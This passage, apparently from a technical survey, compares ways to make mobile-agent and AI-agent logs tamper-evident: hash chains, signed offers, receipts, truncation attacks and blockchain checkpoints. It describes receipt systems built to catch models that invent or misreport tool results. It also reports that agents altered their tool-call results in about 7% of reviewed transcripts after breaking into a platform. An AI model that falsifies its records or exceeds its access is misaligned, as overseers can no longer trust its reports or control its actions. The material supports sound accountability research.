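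Yee and the cryptographer Mihir Bellare worked on this application in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*, a November 1997 report. Yee describes the report as an exact analysis of the security of a MAC scheme with forward integrity. Bellare and Yee (2001) precisely defined forward security in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* and gave general ways to construct schemes that have it.

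*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation and also protects secrecy. An attacker who captures the logging machine cannot read the entries made before the capture, or alter or destroy them undetectably. The guarantee does not cover entries written afterwards, when the attacker controls what the machine records.

Ghaf, a security-focused computing platform, still seals its audit logs this way. Its documentation, *Forward Secure Sealing*, describes a MAC key that moves forward so that an intruder with full control of the machine cannot forge past seals. Ghaf seals the log at intervals that administrators can set. An intruder can rewrite entries made since the last seal, so shorter intervals leave fewer entries exposed.

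Audit logs use the same key evolution, but an audit log has a period of honest operation before the attack. A mobile agent has no such period at a dishonest host such as Airline 3, which can attack from the moment the agent arrives.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Designers of logs for AI agents have mostly returned to hashes, combined with a copy of some hash that the host cannot change. *Agent Flight Recorder* is a recent system that its designers also measured. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, record each action by an agent as an event with eight parts:

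- the tool call that the model proposed;
- the safety rules that the harness checked, and their verdicts;
- any human approval;
- the command that actually ran;
- its effects, including the value it returned;
- the documents and earlier outputs that the agent drew on;
- the versions of the software;
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one.

The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers from logging it. In the fare example, the $380 would appear among the effects of a search.

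The recorder hashes the content of each event and puts that hash in a short record, along with the hash of the previous record. If someone changes a record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. After every 100 events or so, the recorder builds a Merkle tree by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. Someone can then prove that one event belongs to a batch of 100 by supplying about seven other hashes, without revealing the remaining events.

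The recorder combines each root Mₜ with the value from the previous batch, Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. It then publishes the 32-byte Rₜ, called the anchor, on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite. The encrypted events stay off the chain, and the operator can give an auditor the keys to particular events.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two, and counted how often the verifier detected the tampering. In a fork, the attacker produces a second, internally consistent history that branches off the first.

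| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With blockchain anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the final event because no later record pointed to it. The fork is the most relevant test for an untrustworthy host. The hashes don't use a secret key, so a host that controls the whole log can change a fare, recompute the hashes from that point on and produce a consistent record. Only the anchor can reveal the change, and only if the recorder published the anchor before the host made it.

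Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The abstract presents the 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes as the amounts added, but they are totals. The extra time is negligible compared with a web request. The researchers tested the anchoring on a test blockchain and estimated that 100,000 events, in batches of 100, would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, the host would have up to 100 seconds to rewrite a batch. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds and raise the $2.30 cost to $22.95.

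These figures come mainly from artificial workloads, with only 38 events from real coding agents, and the team did not test signed logs or timestamping services for comparison. As in Schneier and Kelsey's work, the system protects only what the recorder wrote before an attacker took over the host. It cannot show that the recorder saw every action, and an operator can delay the anchors unless someone outside watches for them. A travel site that runs its own recorder and is dishonest from the first event can always anchor a false log on schedule.

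### Reasoning that the client stores but cannot change

Model companies instead use a key that never reaches the customer's computer. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers or calls a tool, and it may need those steps again when the tool's result comes back. By late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could all return this reasoning to the customer's software in sealed form. Anthropic attached a signature to each block of reasoning, OpenAI offered an encrypted version, and Google returned what it called a thought signature. The software stores the sealed block and sends it back unchanged with the next request, and the company opens or checks it with its own key.

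The host of the harness has no key to copy here, so it cannot do what Airline 3 did. The model company can use the seal to tell whether the reasoning is its own, but the traveller, who also has no key, cannot use it to check anything.

The seal also does not cover most of what the agent was sent to collect, because the harness supplies tool results to the model as ordinary text. If the travel site changes a fare in that text, the company will seal reasoning about the false fare. The seal does not prevent cherry-picking either, since a valid seal on one block does not show that no other block was ever produced.

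### Where to keep the key

An AI agent could use PRAC with little change. The traveller would give k₁ to a harness on a rented cloud machine, and the harness would tag each tool result before passing it to the model and then replace the key. If an intruder took over the machine at step 300, the first 299 results would be safe, provided that no old keys remained in memory, on disk or in a backup. Most harnesses run in languages that manage memory automatically, as Java does, so their developers would face the same problem as Sanctuary's. A cloud company or travel site that wanted to cheat from the start could copy k₁ at step 1.

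Keeping the key on another computer prevents the copying. The harness would send each result, or its hash, to a service that adds a seal and the time. Jansen and Karygiannis report that Yee considered a timestamping service as another way to provide forward integrity for mobile agents, but worried that an agent might have to wait at each host until the next timestamp. That delay is less of a concern for an AI agent that stays online and sends one request per tool call. An honest service would not backdate a seal, so the host could not change a result tomorrow and pass it off as today's. However, the host could still request a seal on a false result today.

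| Method | What the host can get | What is safe if the host turns dishonest later | What a host that is dishonest from the start can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAC | The current key and all later ones | Results tagged with erased keys | Forge any result |
| Agent Flight Recorder | The whole log, which has no secret sealing key | Events already anchored | Record false events and anchor them |
| Sealing service on another computer | Permission to request seals | Results already sealed | Have false results sealed |
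| Sealed reasoning | The sealed block | The content of the block | Give the model false tool results |

For a traveller who is always online, an outside seal or anchor is better because it does not depend on the host erasing anything. An evolving key is more useful when the agent has to work offline for hours, or between anchors. Neither method can detect that the travel site changed Airline 2's fare before sealing it. To make that change detectable, the airline itself would have to sign the fare.

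## Having each host or service sign what it supplied

If Airline 2 signs its own fare, the private key stays on Airline 2's computer, so Airline 5 can't copy it from the agent. *Protecting the computation results of free-roaming agents* (Karjoth, Asokan and Gülcü, 1998) introduced protocols of this kind, which let the originator check whether a host has altered the agent's results when the agent returns. If hosts have certified public keys, they also can't deny offers they made. *A Proposed Security Protocol for Data Gathering Mobile Agents* (Al-Jaljouli, 2004) gives the formulas for four variants.

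### A chain of signed offers

In the variant with public signatures, host Sᵢ does the following with its offer oᵢ:

1. It encrypts the offer with the originator's public key, together with a random number rᵢ. The result is Enc₀(oᵢ, rᵢ).
2. It computes a chaining value from the previous entry and the identity of the next host: hᵢ = H(Oᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ₊₁).
3. It signs both: Oᵢ = Sigᵢ(Enc₀(oᵢ, rᵢ), hᵢ).
4. It adds Oᵢ to the chain and sends the agent to Sᵢ₊₁.

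Sigᵢ(m) here means the message m together with Sᵢ's signature on it. Without the random number rᵢ, a rival could guess the fare by encrypting each of the few hundred plausible fares with the originator's public key and looking for a match.

Airline 1 has no previous entry to link to, so the traveller starts the chain with a dummy offer o₀. The chain then grows as follows:

| Signer | Chaining value | Encapsulated result |
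|---|---|---|
| Traveller | h₀ = H(r₀, S₁) | O₀ = Sig₀(Enc₀(o₀, r₀), h₀) |
| Airline 1 | h₁ = H(O₀, S₂) | O₁ = Sig₁(Enc₀($420, r₁), h₁) |
| Airline 2 | h₂ = H(O₁, S₃) | O₂ = Sig₂(Enc₀($380, r₂), h₂) |
| Airline 3 | h₃ = H(O₂, S₄) | O₃ = Sig₃(Enc₀($450, r₃), h₃) |

Airline 4 can check every signature and recompute h₁, h₂ and h₃ when the agent arrives, but it cannot read the fares. If it wants to raise Airline 2's fare to $480, it can encrypt "$480" for the traveller, but it cannot sign as Airline 2. It also cannot remove O₂ from the middle of the chain, because Airline 3 has signed h₃, which depends on O₂. It cannot insert an offer between O₂ and O₃, because h₂ names Airline 3 as the next host.

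Airline 2 can no longer revise its own offer, because a new O₂ would not match the hash that Airline 3 signed. With PRAC, a dishonest Airline 3 and an accomplice at Airline 5 could rewrite Airline 4's fare. With signatures, they would need Airline 4's private key to do that, although they could still cut entries off the end of the chain.

### What the other variants gain and lose

Public signatures reveal the route. Anyone who sees the chain learns which airlines the agent has visited. The variant with forward privacy hides this by signing first and encrypting afterwards:

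Oᵢ = (Enc₀(Sigᵢ(oᵢ), rᵢ), hᵢ), where hᵢ = H(Oᵢ₋₁, rᵢ, Sᵢ₊₁).

The hash now includes rᵢ because a rival could otherwise hash the names of all the likely airlines and see which one matches. But only the traveller can check the signatures, so a damaged agent carries on to the end of its trip. Al-Jaljouli also points out that hosts cannot tell who the originator is, because the encryption hides the traveller's signature on O₀ too.

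The other two variants are for hosts without certified keys. In the MAC variant, the entry is Oᵢ = Enc₀(rᵢ, oᵢ, Sᵢ₊₁), and each host updates a secret value and passes it on:

hᵢ₊₁ = H(hᵢ, rᵢ, oᵢ, Sᵢ₊₁).

The traveller decrypts the entries, recomputes the values from the beginning and compares the last one with the value the agent brought home. Airline 5 cannot change Airline 2's fare, because it has neither h₂ nor the random numbers needed to recompute the later values. But a host that keeps its own h can start a new chain from that point, much as it could with a copied PRAC key.

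The last variant uses one-time keys. The traveller creates a key pair for Airline 1, puts the public key y₁ in O₀ and gives Airline 1 the private key. Each airline then creates a pair for the next one and includes the new public key in its own signed entry. If Sig[yᵢ] means a signature that yᵢ verifies, the entry is

Oᵢ = Sig[yᵢ](Enc₀(oᵢ, rᵢ), hᵢ, yᵢ₊₁), where hᵢ = H(Oᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ₊₁).

Anyone who knows the traveller's public key can check O₀, find y₁, use it to check O₁, and continue along the chain. However, Airline 1 created Airline 2's private key, so it can sign as Airline 2. *The Computation Result Protection*, a set of lecture slides, proposes that a trusted third party issue the keys, but that party would have to be online at every stop. In a later protocol, from *Analysis of a Free Roaming Agent Result-Truncation Defense Scheme* by Zhou, Onieva and Lopez, each host creates its own key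 pair and sends only the public key to the host before it.

All four variants keep the offers confidential and are meant to expose changes to earlier ones. They differ in other ways:

| | Public signatures | Forward privacy | MACs | One-time keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can any host check the chain? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Does the chain hide the route? | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Can a host deny its offer later? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
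| Do hosts need certified keys? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The one-time keys only partly hide the route. They don't identify anyone, but hᵢ contains no secret, so a rival can test it against a list of airlines.

Someone shopping for airline tickets would probably do best with public signatures, since a binding quote matters more than keeping the agent's route secret. Someone collecting information from competitors or from the subjects of an investigation might prefer forward privacy.

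### An honest airline signs for the wrong agent

In *Programming Satan's Agents* (2002, first presented in 2001), Roth observed that researchers had concentrated on inventing protocols for mobile agents and published little about breaking them. In his interleaving attack, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, the attacker runs its own agent on an honest host but gives that agent the chain of offers from the agent under attack. The attack requires no stolen keys or dishonest signer.

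Suppose the traveller wants an economy seat and Airline 3 is dishonest. It could proceed as follows:

1. Airline 3 adds its own offer to the traveller's chain and copies the whole chain into an agent of its own. This second agent asks for a flexible business-class seat.
2. Airline 3 sends its agent to Airline 4, which checks the chain and finds every signature and link valid.
3. Airline 4 honestly quotes $1,900 for business class. It encrypts the price for the traveller, whose signature is on O₀, and signs O₄.
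4. Airline 3's agent sends back a copy of O₄. Airline 3 pastes it into the traveller's agent and sends that agent straight to Airline 5.

The traveller opens O₄ and finds a genuine offer of $1,900, signed by Airline 4 and in the right place in the chain. Airline 4 might have quoted $370 for economy, but the traveller's agent never asked for an economy fare. The trick works if the offer contains only a price. If Airline 4 had signed "business class, $1,900", the traveller would have noticed.

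Al-Jaljouli also describes an attacker that repeatedly sends the chain to hosts of its choice, then inserts whichever entry it prefers. In another attack she describes, on the one-time-key variant, the attacker replaces the traveller's signature on O₀ with its own. The airlines then mistake the attacker for the originator and encrypt their fares for it.

Confidential data that an agent carries to a host is open to a similar attack. Ajanta, a mobile agent system, let an originator encrypt data for particular hosts. Roth's German article *Über die Bedeutung eines statischen Kernes für die Sicherheit Mobiler Software-Agenten* (March 2001) explains how an unauthorised host could copy the encrypted data into its own agent and send that agent to an authorised host. The authorised host would decrypt the data as if it belonged to the new agent, which would carry the plain text back to the unauthorised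 host.

### Binding the offers to one agent and one trip

These attacks succeed because nothing connects the data to a particular agent. An attacker can copy an agent's code along with its signature, so signing the code alone is not enough. Roth argued that an owner authorises a program to run only as one particular agent. The owner should therefore sign the code together with details that never change during the trip, such as a unique name, an expiry date and the address for replies.

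Cheng and Wei turned this into a short formula in 2002, which Zhou and colleagues reproduce. They describe an agent as A = (I, C, S), where I is its identity, C its code and S its changing state. The identity consists of a fixed name and a run number that is different for every trip. The originator computes the checksum

h_A = H(I, C)

and signs it. The agent carries the signed checksum, and the originator also includes I in the signed first entry, O₀.

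Before it signs anything, Airline 4 can now hash I with the code it is about to run, compare the result with the traveller's signed checksum, and check that the same I appears in O₀. If Airline 3's agent carries the traveller's checksum, its different code will not match. If it carries a checksum that Airline 3 signed, neither the identity nor the signer will match O₀. The run number exposes offers moved between two of the same agent's trips, as well as a replayed chain.

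The checksum does not cover the agent's changing state. If the traveller's agent keeps the cabin class in a variable, Airline 3 can change "economy" to "business" and send the agent on otherwise unchanged. Airline 4 will find a valid checksum and sign an answer for business class, although the traveller wanted economy.

SeMoA, a mobile agent server from the Fraunhofer Institute for Computer Graphics, reduced this risk. According to Roth and Jalali-Sohi's *Concepts and Architecture of a Security-centric Mobile Agent Server*, each host signed the complete agent, including the changing part, before sending it on. A later host could then, in principle, trace the altered cabin class to Airline 3. A simpler precaution is for Airline 4 to sign the question along with the answer. Some newer systems for AI agents do this by including a hash of the request.

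### Receipts that the agent's own side signs

A receipt is a signed statement that a particular tool call or service request took place and returned a particular result. Current receipt systems differ mainly in who holds the signing key. Suppose the travel site that gets a commission from Airline 5 is running the traveller's AI agent. The agent asks Airline 2 for a fare, and Airline 2 quotes $380.

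*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, in which the agent's runtime does the signing. The runtime, which acts as the harness, sends the request, receives a reply with the $380 fare, and makes a receipt containing hashes of the request and reply, the number of results, and important facts such as the price. It authenticates the receipt with HMAC, a common type of MAC built from a hash function. The model sees the reply and the receipt's identifier but never the HMAC key. If the model then tells the traveller that the fare is $350, a checking program can find the contradiction.

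The system is meant to catch a model that invents or misreports results. Basu tested it on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of them containing a deliberate error. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts, and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the benchmark has equal numbers of six types of error, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six separate rates, which is 87%.

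None of this stops the travel site from falsifying results, because the site operates the runtime and holds its key. It can change the fare before the runtime hashes the reply, or make a receipt for a request it never sent. The traveller has no key to check the HMAC.

A smaller gap remains even when the key is safe. The signature formula in the paper covers only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, although Basu says that changing the number of results invalidates the signature. Someone who could edit stored receipts could therefore change that number or the extracted price and leave the signature valid. To detect this, a checker would have to recompute both from the original reply, whose hash the signature does cover.

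Maxwell's *Epistemic Guard* (2026) moves the key into a proxy, a separate program on the same computer. The proxy passes messages between the agent and its tools using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. It puts a digital signature on the receipt for each call, instead of a MAC, and removes the private key from the settings it passes to the tool programs.

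For the fare request, the proxy would sign a receipt recording the $380 as the tool returned it. A faulty or hijacked agent could not alter that receipt. It also could not pass off a failed request as successful, because the proxy records whether a call succeeded, failed, crashed or never ran. In Maxwell's tests, the proxy classified all 40 trial calls correctly, and verification rejected all 200 receipts he had altered.

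Epistemic Guard also compares the agent's final message with the receipts. In 60 live trials, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but wrongly flagged 13 of 34 sound ones. This false alarm rate may be tolerable when a false alarm only makes the agent rewrite its message, but it is too high for a traveller to treat each alarm as evidence of cheating.

Moving the key to another program protects against the agent but not against the host. Maxwell assumes that the computer's operating system is trustworthy, but the travel site controls it and can take the key or run an altered proxy. The site could also leave the proxy alone and connect it to a fake airline service that returns $480. Maxwell acknowledges that a server returning false data still receives a validly signed receipt.

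### Receipts that the airline signs

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, gives the signing key to the service that receives the request, as Karjoth and colleagues did with their hosts. His protocol, Sello, handles the fare request in these steps:

1. The travel site's harness sends Airline 2 the request and an authorisation token. The token contains the traveller's public encryption key, and the token's issuer has signed it.
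2. Airline 2 checks the issuer's signature and takes the traveller's key from the token.
3. It replies to the harness with $380.
4. It writes a receipt containing the type of request, hashes of the request and the reply, the outcome and the time.
5. It encrypts the receipt for the traveller and signs it with its own private key.
6. It sends the receipt to a transparency log, a public record that only accepts additions. The log returns a proof that it has included the receipt.

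The traveller hashes the token, searches the log for that hash, checks the proof and Airline 2's signature, and decrypts the receipt. The receipt never passes through the travel site. As with the public signatures of 1998, outsiders can see who signed each entry but not what it contains.

The travel site cannot forge a receipt for $480, because it does not have Airline 2's key. It can still give the model a reply with a $480 fare, but if the traveller hashes that reply from the transcript, the result will not match the hash in the receipt. The traveller would know that the reply had changed but not the true fare, since the receipt contains only a hash. Airline 2 could solve this by putting the fare in one of the optional fields that Sello provides.

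The site can also use the token to send its own request. Airline 2 cannot tell which program is calling, so it will sign a receipt for a business-class fare that the model never requested. This is close to Roth's attack, but the receipt includes a hash of the request, so the traveller can see that it differs from the expected hash. The token can also serve as Cheng and Wei's run number, as long as the traveller uses a new one for each trip. If the traveller reuses a token, last week's receipts would appear in the same search.

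The traveller also needs to control who issues the token. If the travel site issues it, the site can insert its own encryption key, and Airline 2 will encrypt the receipts for the site instead of the traveller.

| What the travel site might do | Tool receipts | Epistemic Guard | Notarized Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the fare before the model reads it | Receipt matches the false fare | Receipt can match the false fare | Hashes do not match |
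| Invent a reply from Airline 2 | Can forge a receipt | Can forge a receipt | Cannot forge a receipt |
| Ask for a different ticket | Can hide it | Can hide it | Hash of the request does not match |
| Never ask Airline 2 | Can forge a receipt | Can forge a receipt | No receipt |

Sello does not detect a service that lies. Airline 5 could cooperate with the travel site and sign a receipt for a request that never took place. Figuera assumes that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest, and suggests comparing receipts when one action involves several services. That might work for a booking that involves an airline and a bank, but it would not help with a single fare, which only one airline knows.

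A thief who stole Airline 2's key could sign a false receipt and backdate it. Figuera therefore checks whether the key was still valid when the log added the receipt, a time the thief cannot choose. Receipts logged before Airline 2 cancelled the key remain acceptable, so forgeries logged between the theft and the cancellation also pass.

The cryptography takes little time or space. On a laptop, making a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, and each signed receipt was 467 bytes. Figuera used a simulated log, so these times exclude the delay in reaching a real one. An airline could avoid that delay by replying first and sending the receipt afterwards.

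### When services do not sign

Figuera writes that no service had adopted Sello in 2026, and that services have no particular reason to. An airline may even have a reason to refuse, since a signed quote is evidence that a traveller can use against it. The airline would also bear the burden of signing quotes mostly for the traveller's benefit.

Most other receipt systems avoid the problem by not asking the service to do anything. Of the seven that Figuera compares with Sello, six leave the signing to the agent, its platform, or a proxy or gateway on the operator's side. This makes them easier to deploy, but a dishonest operator can forge their receipts. In the seventh, Signet, the MCP server signs its responses with its own key. Figuera describes this feature, but his comparison table does not list Signet as a system in which the receiving service signs.

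If the source did not sign its information, the traveller can look for the same information elsewhere. Basu proposes several checks for agents whose tool calls the runtime cannot observe, including fetching every cited web page again, repeating calculations and consulting independent sources. In his benchmark, NabaOS caught 78.4% of invented sources. The checks add 200–500 milliseconds and need to run on a computer that the travel site does not control.

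Fetching a page again works well for a published report but less well for an air fare, which may have changed. The traveller would learn more by sending a few requests directly to the airlines while the agent is working, without telling the travel site which ones.

The travel site can also falsify the comparison if only some airlines sign their fares. Suppose only Airline 2 signs. The site cannot change Airline 2's $380 fare, but it can report Airline 5's unsigned $390 fare as $370 and recommend it. The traveller discovers the real price only when paying. The site could also leave Airline 2 out and claim it did not reply. A missing receipt is suspicious only if the traveller knows that Airline 2 signs every reply, including refusals and errors.

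## Detecting results that have been removed

In a chain of signed offers, each entry depends on the one before it and names the next stop. It contains nothing about the stops after that one, so two dishonest hosts can remove everything the agent collected between its visits to them.

### Cutting out Airlines 3 and 4

Suppose Airlines 2 and 5 collude, and the agent uses the chain with public signatures, where host Sᵢ signs its encrypted offer together with hᵢ = H(Oᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ₊₁). The agent reaches Airline 5 carrying O₀ to O₄. Airline 5 asks Airline 2 for a new entry, O₂′, which names Airline 5 as the next stop. Airline 5 then replaces O₂, O₃ and O₄ with O₂′ and adds its own offer.

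| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | O₀, O₁, O₂, O₃, O₄, O₅ | O₀, O₁, O₂′, O₅′ |
| Airline 2's link | h₂ = H(O₁, S₃) | h₂′ = H(O₁, S₅) |
| Airline 5's link | h₅ = H(O₄, S₀) | h₅′ = H(O₂′, S₀) |
| Fares | $420, $380, $450, $400, $390 | $420, $410, $415 |
| Best offer | Airline 2, $380 | Airline 2, $410 |

Every signature and hash in the shorter chain is valid, because each airline in it signed its own entry. Airline 2 earns $30 more, which it can share with Airline 5. Airline 4's $400 offer would have beaten the new price, but the traveller never sees it. The two airlines cannot read the offers they delete, but both benefit from having fewer rivals.

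Airline 5 could not have done this alone. If it had removed only O₄, the traveller would have found that O₃ still gave Airline 4 as the next stop. But a single airline can do it if the agent visits twice, because the airline can go back to the copy of the agent that it kept from the first visit.

Al-Jaljouli compared nine protocols for protecting the data of mobile agents and found that cooperating hosts could truncate the results in eight of them. The ninth only delivers secret data to chosen hosts, so it has no collected results to truncate.

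### A second signature from the previous host

Cheng and Wei (2002), in *Defenses against the Truncation of Computation Results of Free-Roaming Agents*, proposed that each host should need a second signature from the host before it. Zhou and colleagues set out the protocol in full. At Airline 2 it works as follows:

1. Airline 2 signs its offer, encrypts it for the traveller and adds the link h₂ = H(O₁, r₂, S₃), where r₂ is a random number.
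2. It sends this draft back to Airline 1.
3. Airline 1 checks its record of departed agents. If it has not yet signed an entry for this agent, it signs the draft, which becomes O₂.
4. Airline 2 checks the co-signature and sends the agent to Airline 3.

This stops the cut described above. Airline 2 needs a co-signature on O₂′, but Airline 1 has already signed O₂ and will refuse to sign again. The traveller co-signs the first airline's entry, so must stay online for at least the first stop.

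Airline 1 signs with a temporary key instead of its certified one, because a certified signature would reveal the agent's route to anyone who read the chain. The protocol also checks that neighbouring hosts are different, which stops a host from adding two entries in a row and acting as its own predecessor. But this check requires each host to reveal its identity to the next two hosts on the route, which slightly weakens forward privacy.

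Every stop now involves an extra exchange of messages, and each host must remain reachable and keep records after the agent has left.

### An agent that turns back

Zhou and colleagues found a route on which the co-signing fails. In Cheng and Wei's protocol, each host creates the temporary key pair that the next host uses for co-signing, so Airline 2 creates Airline 3's key pair and knows the private key.

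Suppose the agent goes from Airline 2 to Airline 3, returns to Airline 2 (perhaps to ask for a better price), and then visits Airlines 4 and 5. Airline 3 is supposed to co-sign Airline 2's second entry. But Airline 2 has Airline 3's temporary key, so it can produce as many of Airline 3's co-signatures as it likes.

| Position | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| O₁ | Airline 1 | Airline 1 |
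| O₂ | Airline 2 | Airline 2 |
| O₃ | Airline 3 | Airline 3 |
| O₄ | Airline 2 again, next stop Airline 4 | Airline 2 again, next stop Airline 5 |
| O₅ | Airline 4 | Airline 5 |
| O₆ | Airline 5 | (none) |

Airline 2 writes a new fourth entry, signs it as Airline 3 and passes the shortened chain to Airline 5, without Airline 4's offer. The check on neighbouring hosts does not detect the removal, because no two neighbours on this route are the same.

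The simplest remedy is to forbid an agent from going straight back to the host it just left. Zhou and colleagues preferred to have each host generate its own temporary key pair, so that Airline 2 never learns Airline 3's private key.

Airline 2 could still cheat by replacing the public key in Airline 3's entry with one of its own, because it co-signs that entry. In their later protocol, Zhou and colleagues therefore have Airline 3 also include that public key in its offer, which it signs with its certified key and encrypts for the traveller. If Airline 2 substitutes another key, the traveller finds two different keys and knows that something is wrong.

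The repaired protocol withstands two colluding hosts but not three. On the original route, Airlines 2 and 5 could remove the results from Airlines 3 and 4 only if Airline 1 also co-signed the new entry. Zhou and colleagues say the protocol is straightforward to extend to more colluders, though this would presumably require more co-signers, all of them reachable.

Even the figure of two may be optimistic. In *a kind of attack to free roaming mobile agent data integrity protection*, Ma and Li (2011) report another attack on the Cheng–Wei protocol, in which two colluding hosts can truncate the data with some probability. They write that the attack works against protocols based on a chain of proofs, and the repaired version also fits that description.

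### What formal verification found

Designers kept finding such flaws by hand, so some researchers turned to formal verification, in which software searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Hannotin, Maggi and Sisto, in *Using Process Algebras to Formally Specify Mobile Agent Data Integrity Properties*, showed how to include dishonest hosts in such a model. They represent an agent's move between hosts as a message. A single intruder can read, block and rewrite every message, but cannot break the cryptography. They model a dishonest host by giving the intruder that host's private key, and colluding hosts by giving it all of their private keys.

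Hannotin and colleagues define integrity by comparing the real protocol with an ideal one in which the originator, after the usual checks, always gets the true data. The protocol is sound if no test can tell the two apart. Their example is a protocol by Corradi, Montanari and Stefanelli, in which the agent carries a check value, MICᵢ = H(Dᵢ, Cᵢ, MICᵢ₋₁), where Dᵢ is the data from host i and Cᵢ is a secret that the agent hashes once at each stop. The model contains one honest host followed by one dishonest host, so it cannot represent collusion between hosts. The researchers note, as the protocol's designers had, that the protocol fails if malicious hosts cooperate or the agent collects data from a host twice. Hannotin and colleagues also tried existing verification tools on a case study in *Formal Specification and Verification of Mobile Agent Data Integrity Properties* (2001).

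*Formal methods in the Enhancement of The Data Security Protocols* (Al-Jaljouli, 2005) analyses a protocol from *A Configurable Mobile Agent Data Protection Protocol* (Maggi and Sisto, 2003). Al-Jaljouli's tool, the Symbolic Trace Analyzer, quickly found an attack in which an adversary could impersonate the originator by replacing its signature, as in the attack on the one-time-key chain.

The tool did not find the truncation attack. Maggi and Sisto had already reported that a host could remove results if the agent visited it twice, and Al-Jaljouli writes that formal analysis would not detect this. The tool may have missed the attack because the originator in her model accepts only a message with exactly three offers, from hosts A, B and C, so an attacker can never succeed by returning two. A real traveller with a free-roaming agent does not know how many offers to expect.

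Al-Jaljouli then repaired the protocol and tested it in four settings, including one where hosts A and C conspired. The tool found no attack, even in the largest test, where it explored 986,413 symbolic configurations. This is reasonable evidence that she fixed the impersonation flaw, but it provides little evidence about truncation because the repaired model also expects exactly three offers.

### Asking the host to forget

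Al-Jaljouli's own defence against truncation has the agent ask each host to clear its memory before sending the agent on. Airline 2 would then have no earlier copy to go back to. She acknowledges that a host may ignore the request, and suggests that each host sign a record showing that it ran the line of code that makes the request. The originator could ask for this record later.

Like erasing a PRAC key, this helps against someone who breaks into an honest host later, but not against a dishonest host. Airline 2 can clear the working memory and sign a truthful record while keeping a copy of the agent on another disk. In her argument for the general case, Al-Jaljouli treats the request as proof that the host no longer has the old state. Her 2004 protocol assumes that hosts run the agent's code correctly, but the traveller cannot make them do so.

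The 2004 protocol also includes a counter that a host can move forward but not back. The traveller starts it at a secret random number r, and each host replaces the current value with its hash. If the agent returns with x offers, the counter should equal hˣ(r), meaning r hashed x times. If Airline 5 deletes two offers on its own, the traveller can detect it, because Airline 5 cannot reverse the hash to reset the counter. The check fails if Airline 2 colludes with Airline 5 and supplies the earlier value.

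### One host at every stop

When an AI agent stays on one machine, the travel site running its harness acts as every host on the route. The site would hold every co-signing key, so a scheme that resists three or four colluding hosts would protect the results no better than one that resists two.

Some evidence therefore has to leave the machine before the site sees the result it might delete. If the site sends the traveller a hash only after Airline 2 replies, it can see the cheap $380 fare first and then send nothing. The site can instead be required to send a commitment, which is a hash that fixes what a record contains without revealing it, before making the request. The traveller then knows that the agent was about to ask Airline 2, and will notice if no answer appears.

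The agent itself may also tamper with the record. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that agents altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026).

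### A checkpoint before every tool call

Hua and colleagues designed a system in which a company that runs agents deposits money to back specific promises, such as never emailing anyone outside an approved list. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain, holds the deposit and pays a user who proves that the agent broke a promise. Because the company might delete the evidence, the user's computer keeps a signed trail of checkpoints.

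Let Tₙ be the record of event n, such as a tool call and its result. The checkpoints form a chain:

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁ ‖ H(Tₙ))

The result of a call does not exist before the call, so the checkpoint that precedes it covers only the request:

c*ₙ₊₁ = H(cₙ ‖ H(tool, arguments, call ID))

If the travel site used this system, the request to Airline 2 would go as follows:

1. At the start of the session, the recording software in the harness creates a signing key and registers the public half with the smart contract.
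2. Before contacting Airline 2, the software signs c*ₙ₊₁ and sends it to the traveller's computer.
3. The traveller's computer checks the signature, checks that the checkpoint continues the chain, and stores it. The software makes the request only after this.
4. Airline 2 quotes $380. The software writes the full record Tₙ₊₁, then signs cₙ₊₁ and sends it to the traveller.
5. After every ten records or 30 seconds, the software also writes a hash of the whole record so far to Base, a low-cost network built on Ethereum.

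When a user files a claim, the company has three days to produce the full record. An independent verifier compares it with the user's latest checkpoint and the hashes on the blockchain. If the record is missing or does not match, the verifier rules against the company as if it had broken the promise, so the company gains nothing by deleting evidence. An honest company can also lose if its computer crashes before saving a record that the user's checkpoint covers.

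Hua and colleagues tested deletion with an agent that wrote a file outside its permitted folder. The company then removed that action from its records before committing them to the blockchain. A claim failed without the user's checkpoint, because the remaining record showed no violation, but succeeded when the checkpoint was included. The researchers ran each case only once, but the outcome follows from the design.

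The result assumes that the company uses the recording software unmodified and that the software sees every tool call. The signing key is on the company's machine. A travel site that is dishonest from the start could alter the software, contact Airline 2 without announcing it, or report a timeout instead of the $380. The system is designed for the case where a company records honestly and later wants to change the record.

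A full record is also of limited use if it lacks the necessary details. On three sets of test tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The figure rose to 79.8% after Hua and colleagues changed two of the test harnesses to record details such as user approvals in a structured form.

### Delays and costs

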